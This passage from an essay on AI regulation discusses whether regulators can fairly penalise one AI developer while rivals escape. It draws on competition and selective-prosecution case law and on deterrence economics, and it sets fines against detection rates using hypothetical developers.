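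Guardian therefore benefited from an error that had favoured its rivals, which is hard to reconcile fully with the rule against relying on unlawful favours. This is partly because Guardian wanted a smaller fine rather than none, and EU judges have full power to change the amount. Its rivals were not parties to the appeal, so the judges could restore the balance only by lowering Guardian's fine. In a later case about a heat stabiliser cartel, the EU's General Court held that the Commission should have divided a reduction proportionally between comparable companies, according to Mondaq.

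British judges have given equality less weight. The Office of Fair Trading repaid a penalty to TM Retail because of an assurance it had given the company in 2008. Gallaher and Somerfield, also part of the investigation, asked for the same treatment. The New Law Journal (2018) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused their request. Lord Carnwath said that domestic law "does not recognise equal treatment as a distinct principle of administrative law".

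### Proving a bad motive

Under the US Constitution, a defendant can sometimes stop a well-founded prosecution by showing that it was selective. The defendant must show that officials spared other people in a similar position and chose the defendant for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of free speech. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), San Francisco had refused about 200 Chinese applicants permission to run laundries in wooden buildings while allowing about 80 others to do so. The Supreme Court freed two men convicted of running laundries without permission.

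Claims of selective prosecution rarely succeed. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants in a crack cocaine case pointed out that all 24 similar cases their lawyers' office had closed in a year involved black defendants. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to obtain the prosecutors' files, because the defendants had not identified people of other races whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't.

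*Wayte v. United States* (1985) is closer to the problem of developers whose records are easier to check. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for a possible military draft. The government prosecuted only those who reported themselves or were reported by others, including David Wayte, who had written to officials that he would not register. The Supreme Court upheld this policy because the government had not singled Wayte out for his protest. A regulator that mostly charged developers with open records would probably win a similar case, even if its policy encouraged other developers to hide their records.

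A company can claim unequal treatment even if it does not belong to a persecuted group. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one", meaning that officials had intentionally treated her differently from people in a similar position without any rational basis. In 2008, however, the Court suggested that this test is a poor fit for some discretionary decisions. For example, a police officer who stops one of many speeding drivers does not need to explain why that driver got the ticket.

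So A would probably lose if its only argument were that B had also skipped tests. It would have a much better case if the regulator had ignored a dozen identical violations and then charged A one week after A's chief executive criticised the government, because the comparison would then be evidence of retaliation.

### How well the pattern holds

These cases mostly suggest that courts decide guilt without comparing violators, but may compare them when considering timing, remedies and the enforcer's motives. *Armstrong*, for example, treats selective prosecution as a complaint about the prosecutor's reasons, separate from whether the defendant committed the offence. But a successful complaint can end the prosecution, so a guilty defendant may go free.

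Violators also have little room to contest the timing of enforcement by comparing themselves with competitors. The American cases allow an agency to consider competitors before it enforces an order, but Moog, Niehoff and Universal-Rundle had no right to make it wait.

Legislators can also make whether a firm has broken the law depend on what its competitors did. Under the American law on price discrimination, a seller can defend a lower price by showing that it was matching a competitor's price in good faith. Universal-Rundle raised this defence but offered no evidence for it. An AI law could similarly excuse a developer for weakening its safeguards to match a rival's, and courts would then have to compare the two sets of safeguards. That would be a bad defence to a charge of endangering the public, since one reckless release could excuse many others.

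### Why rare detection calls for larger fines

Suppose breaking a rule gains a developer $10 million and the regulator catches one violation in five. If the fine is also $10 million, the developer gains $8 million on average (10 − 0.2 × 10), so the fine will not deter it. If g is the gain, p the chance of being caught and F the fine, breaking the rule stops being profitable when

p × F ≥ g, or F ≥ g / p.

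Here F must be at least $10 million / 0.2, or $50 million. If the regulator also confiscates the $10 million gain, a further penalty of $40 million is enough. The economist Gary Becker developed this kind of reasoning in an influential 1968 paper.

A regulator could instead catch more violations. If it caught half of them, the fine could fall to $20 million. Better detection is the only option when a company cannot pay the larger fine. If developer C could pay at most $12.5 million without going bankrupt, the regulator would have to catch at least 80% of violations worth $10 million. Research on crime also generally finds that more certain punishment deters people better than harsher punishment, though large companies may calculate their risks more carefully than most criminals.

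### Do unlucky violators pay for lucky ones?

If five developers each gain $10 million by breaking the rule and the regulator catches only A, A pays $50 million, the combined gain of all five. A could complain that it is paying for the other four, who each keep their $10 million.

The usual reply is that A is being fined for the risk it chose to take. The fine is $50 million because a violator has a one-in-five chance of being detected, and it would be the same if nobody else had broken the rule. All five developers faced the same expected penalty of $10 million, and A could have avoided it by complying.

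This reply works best for repeat offenders. If A breaks the rule five times, gains $10 million each time and is caught once, a $50 million fine only takes back what A gained. Judge Richard Posner used similar reasoning in 2003 when he upheld large punitive damages against a motel that had knowingly rented rooms with bedbugs. He wrote that a wrongdoer who is caught half the time should pay twice as much, to make up for the times he gets away.

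A fine can be too harsh for the violation even if everyone ran the same risk. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer in a case with $1 million in compensation. Utah's highest court had justified the award partly by the claim that the insurer would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. If fines equal the gain divided by the chance of punishment, a $1,000 gain at those odds would bring a $50 million fine.

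Whether $50 million is excessive depends on what A did. If A skipped a test that might have prevented a catastrophe, the danger may justify a fine far above what A gained. If A filed a report late, the regulator should inspect more often instead of multiplying the fine. Large fines also do more harm when the regulator penalises an innocent developer.

The appeal to equal risk also fails if some developers are much easier to catch. Suppose the regulator would catch half of A's violations but only a tenth of B's, because A lets evaluators inspect its records and B does not. The average penalties then look like this.

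| Fine for a violation that gains $10 million | A's average penalty | B's average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million for both | $25 million | $5 million |
| $20 million for A, $100 million for B | $10 million | $10 million |

The equal fine punishes openness and does not deter B. The adjusted fines deter both developers and give B a reason to open its records. If B had chosen secrecy, it would have little basis for complaint.

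Nobody can count undetected violations, so the regulator would have to estimate the odds that a violation is caught. It could audit a few randomly chosen developers thoroughly. If these audits uncovered ten violations and ordinary inspections had found two of them, it could estimate that ordinary inspections catch about one in five. It should publish the resulting scale of fines in advance, so that developers know what they risk and officials cannot inflate the fine for a company they dislike.

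### What current AI penalties would deter

California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The White House accord imposes no fines.

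With a one-in-five chance of detection, a fine can deter only violations worth up to a fifth of its amount. The maximum fines for the three imaginary developers would therefore deter violations worth up to the following amounts.

| Developer | Maximum EU fine | Gain it would deter | Gain a $1 million fine in California would deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $180 million | $36 million | $200,000 |
| B | $30 million | $6 million | $200,000 |
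| C | €15 million | €3 million | $200,000 |

California's penalties could still be enough to make developers file their paperwork, especially if officials count each missing report as a separate violation. They would do little to deter a large developer that could save millions by breaking a promise in its safety framework, although it might also fear lawsuits and lost customers. The EU's maximum fine is a much greater threat, but it is 3% of revenue for A and B and, at roughly equal exchange rates, 15% for C. The Commission can impose a smaller fine, and it has to consider proportionality and the seriousness and duration of the violation.

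Letting B escape also makes it harder to deter A. Suppose, as before, that waiting three months for safety tests costs A $20 million if B waits too, but $200 million if B goes ahead. If A has a one-in-five chance of being fined for skipping the wait, deterring it would take a fine of $100 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second. The EU's maximum fine of $180 million would be enough only if B also complied. Enforcing the rules against B would therefore reduce the fine needed to deter A, which gives the regulator a practical reason as well as a moral one to treat both alike.

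The government could sometimes delay a developer's next release instead of imposing a huge fine. If the developer had gained three months by skipping tests, a three-month delay would remove the advantage. But if violators had only a one-in-five chance of being caught, the delay would have to last 15 months to deter them. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day suspensions are only for imminent catastrophic risks, so the government could not use them as an ordinary penalty.

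### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

Suppose five domestic and five foreign developers break the same rule, each gaining $10 million, and the regulator catches four of the domestic developers and none of the foreign ones. Because it catches 80% of the domestic violators, a fine of $12.5 million ($10 million divided by 0.8) is enough to deter them. If it used the 40% rate for all ten violators instead, the fine would be $25 million. The domestic developers would then be paying for the foreign developers' escape, and the extra money would deter nobody abroad. The regulator should therefore calculate the fine from the chance of catching developers like the one it is penalising.

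An AI regulator should also check whether foreign developers are out of reach. In its 1988 judgment in the wood pulp case, the European Court of Justice allowed the Commission to act against producers outside the Community because they had carried out their agreement inside it. An AI regulator could likewise require foreign developers to accept inspections before selling to domestic customers. If it doubted that it could collect a fine, it could ask for a deposit. If a violator had a one-in-five chance of being penalised, a deposit of $50 million would cover the fine needed to deter a violation worth $10 million.

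These measures would not affect a foreign developer that sold nothing in the country, even if it competed with A elsewhere. But the regulator has no power over such a developer, so it would not be treating A unfairly by enforcing the rules. If the lack of foreign enforcement made a limit on research pointless or ruinous, it would be better for the legislature to reconsider the limit for all domestic developers than for the regulator to quietly excuse the ones it caught.

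### When the regulator chooses not to act

If the regulator has authority over B and good evidence against it, the regulator should explain why it has charged only A. It may have the staff for only one case and start with the more dangerous model, or it may choose cases at random. Either policy would be fair if it applied to everyone, but sparing B because its owner supports the government would be unfair.

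A penalised developer may have trouble forcing the regulator to charge a rival that escaped. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. An AI law could give developers some protection by letting them submit evidence about a rival and requiring the regulator to reply with reasons within, say, 60 days. An independent inspector could review confidential cases.

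If the regulator is found to have favoured B over A, the remedy should depend on what it required of A. The regulator could suspend or reduce A's fine, since A can reasonably object to paying while B keeps its gains. If it ordered A to finish the safety tests, it should keep that order in place and immediately give B the same one.

Sometimes a regulator lacks the money or evidence to act only because of a choice somebody made. A legislature might give it wide powers but only enough money to inspect one company, or officials might never ask for records they are entitled to see. A court would probably still uphold A's fine, but A could fairly blame the legislature or those officials for B's escape. The legislature could correct this by funding more inspections, and the officials could correct it by asking for B's records.
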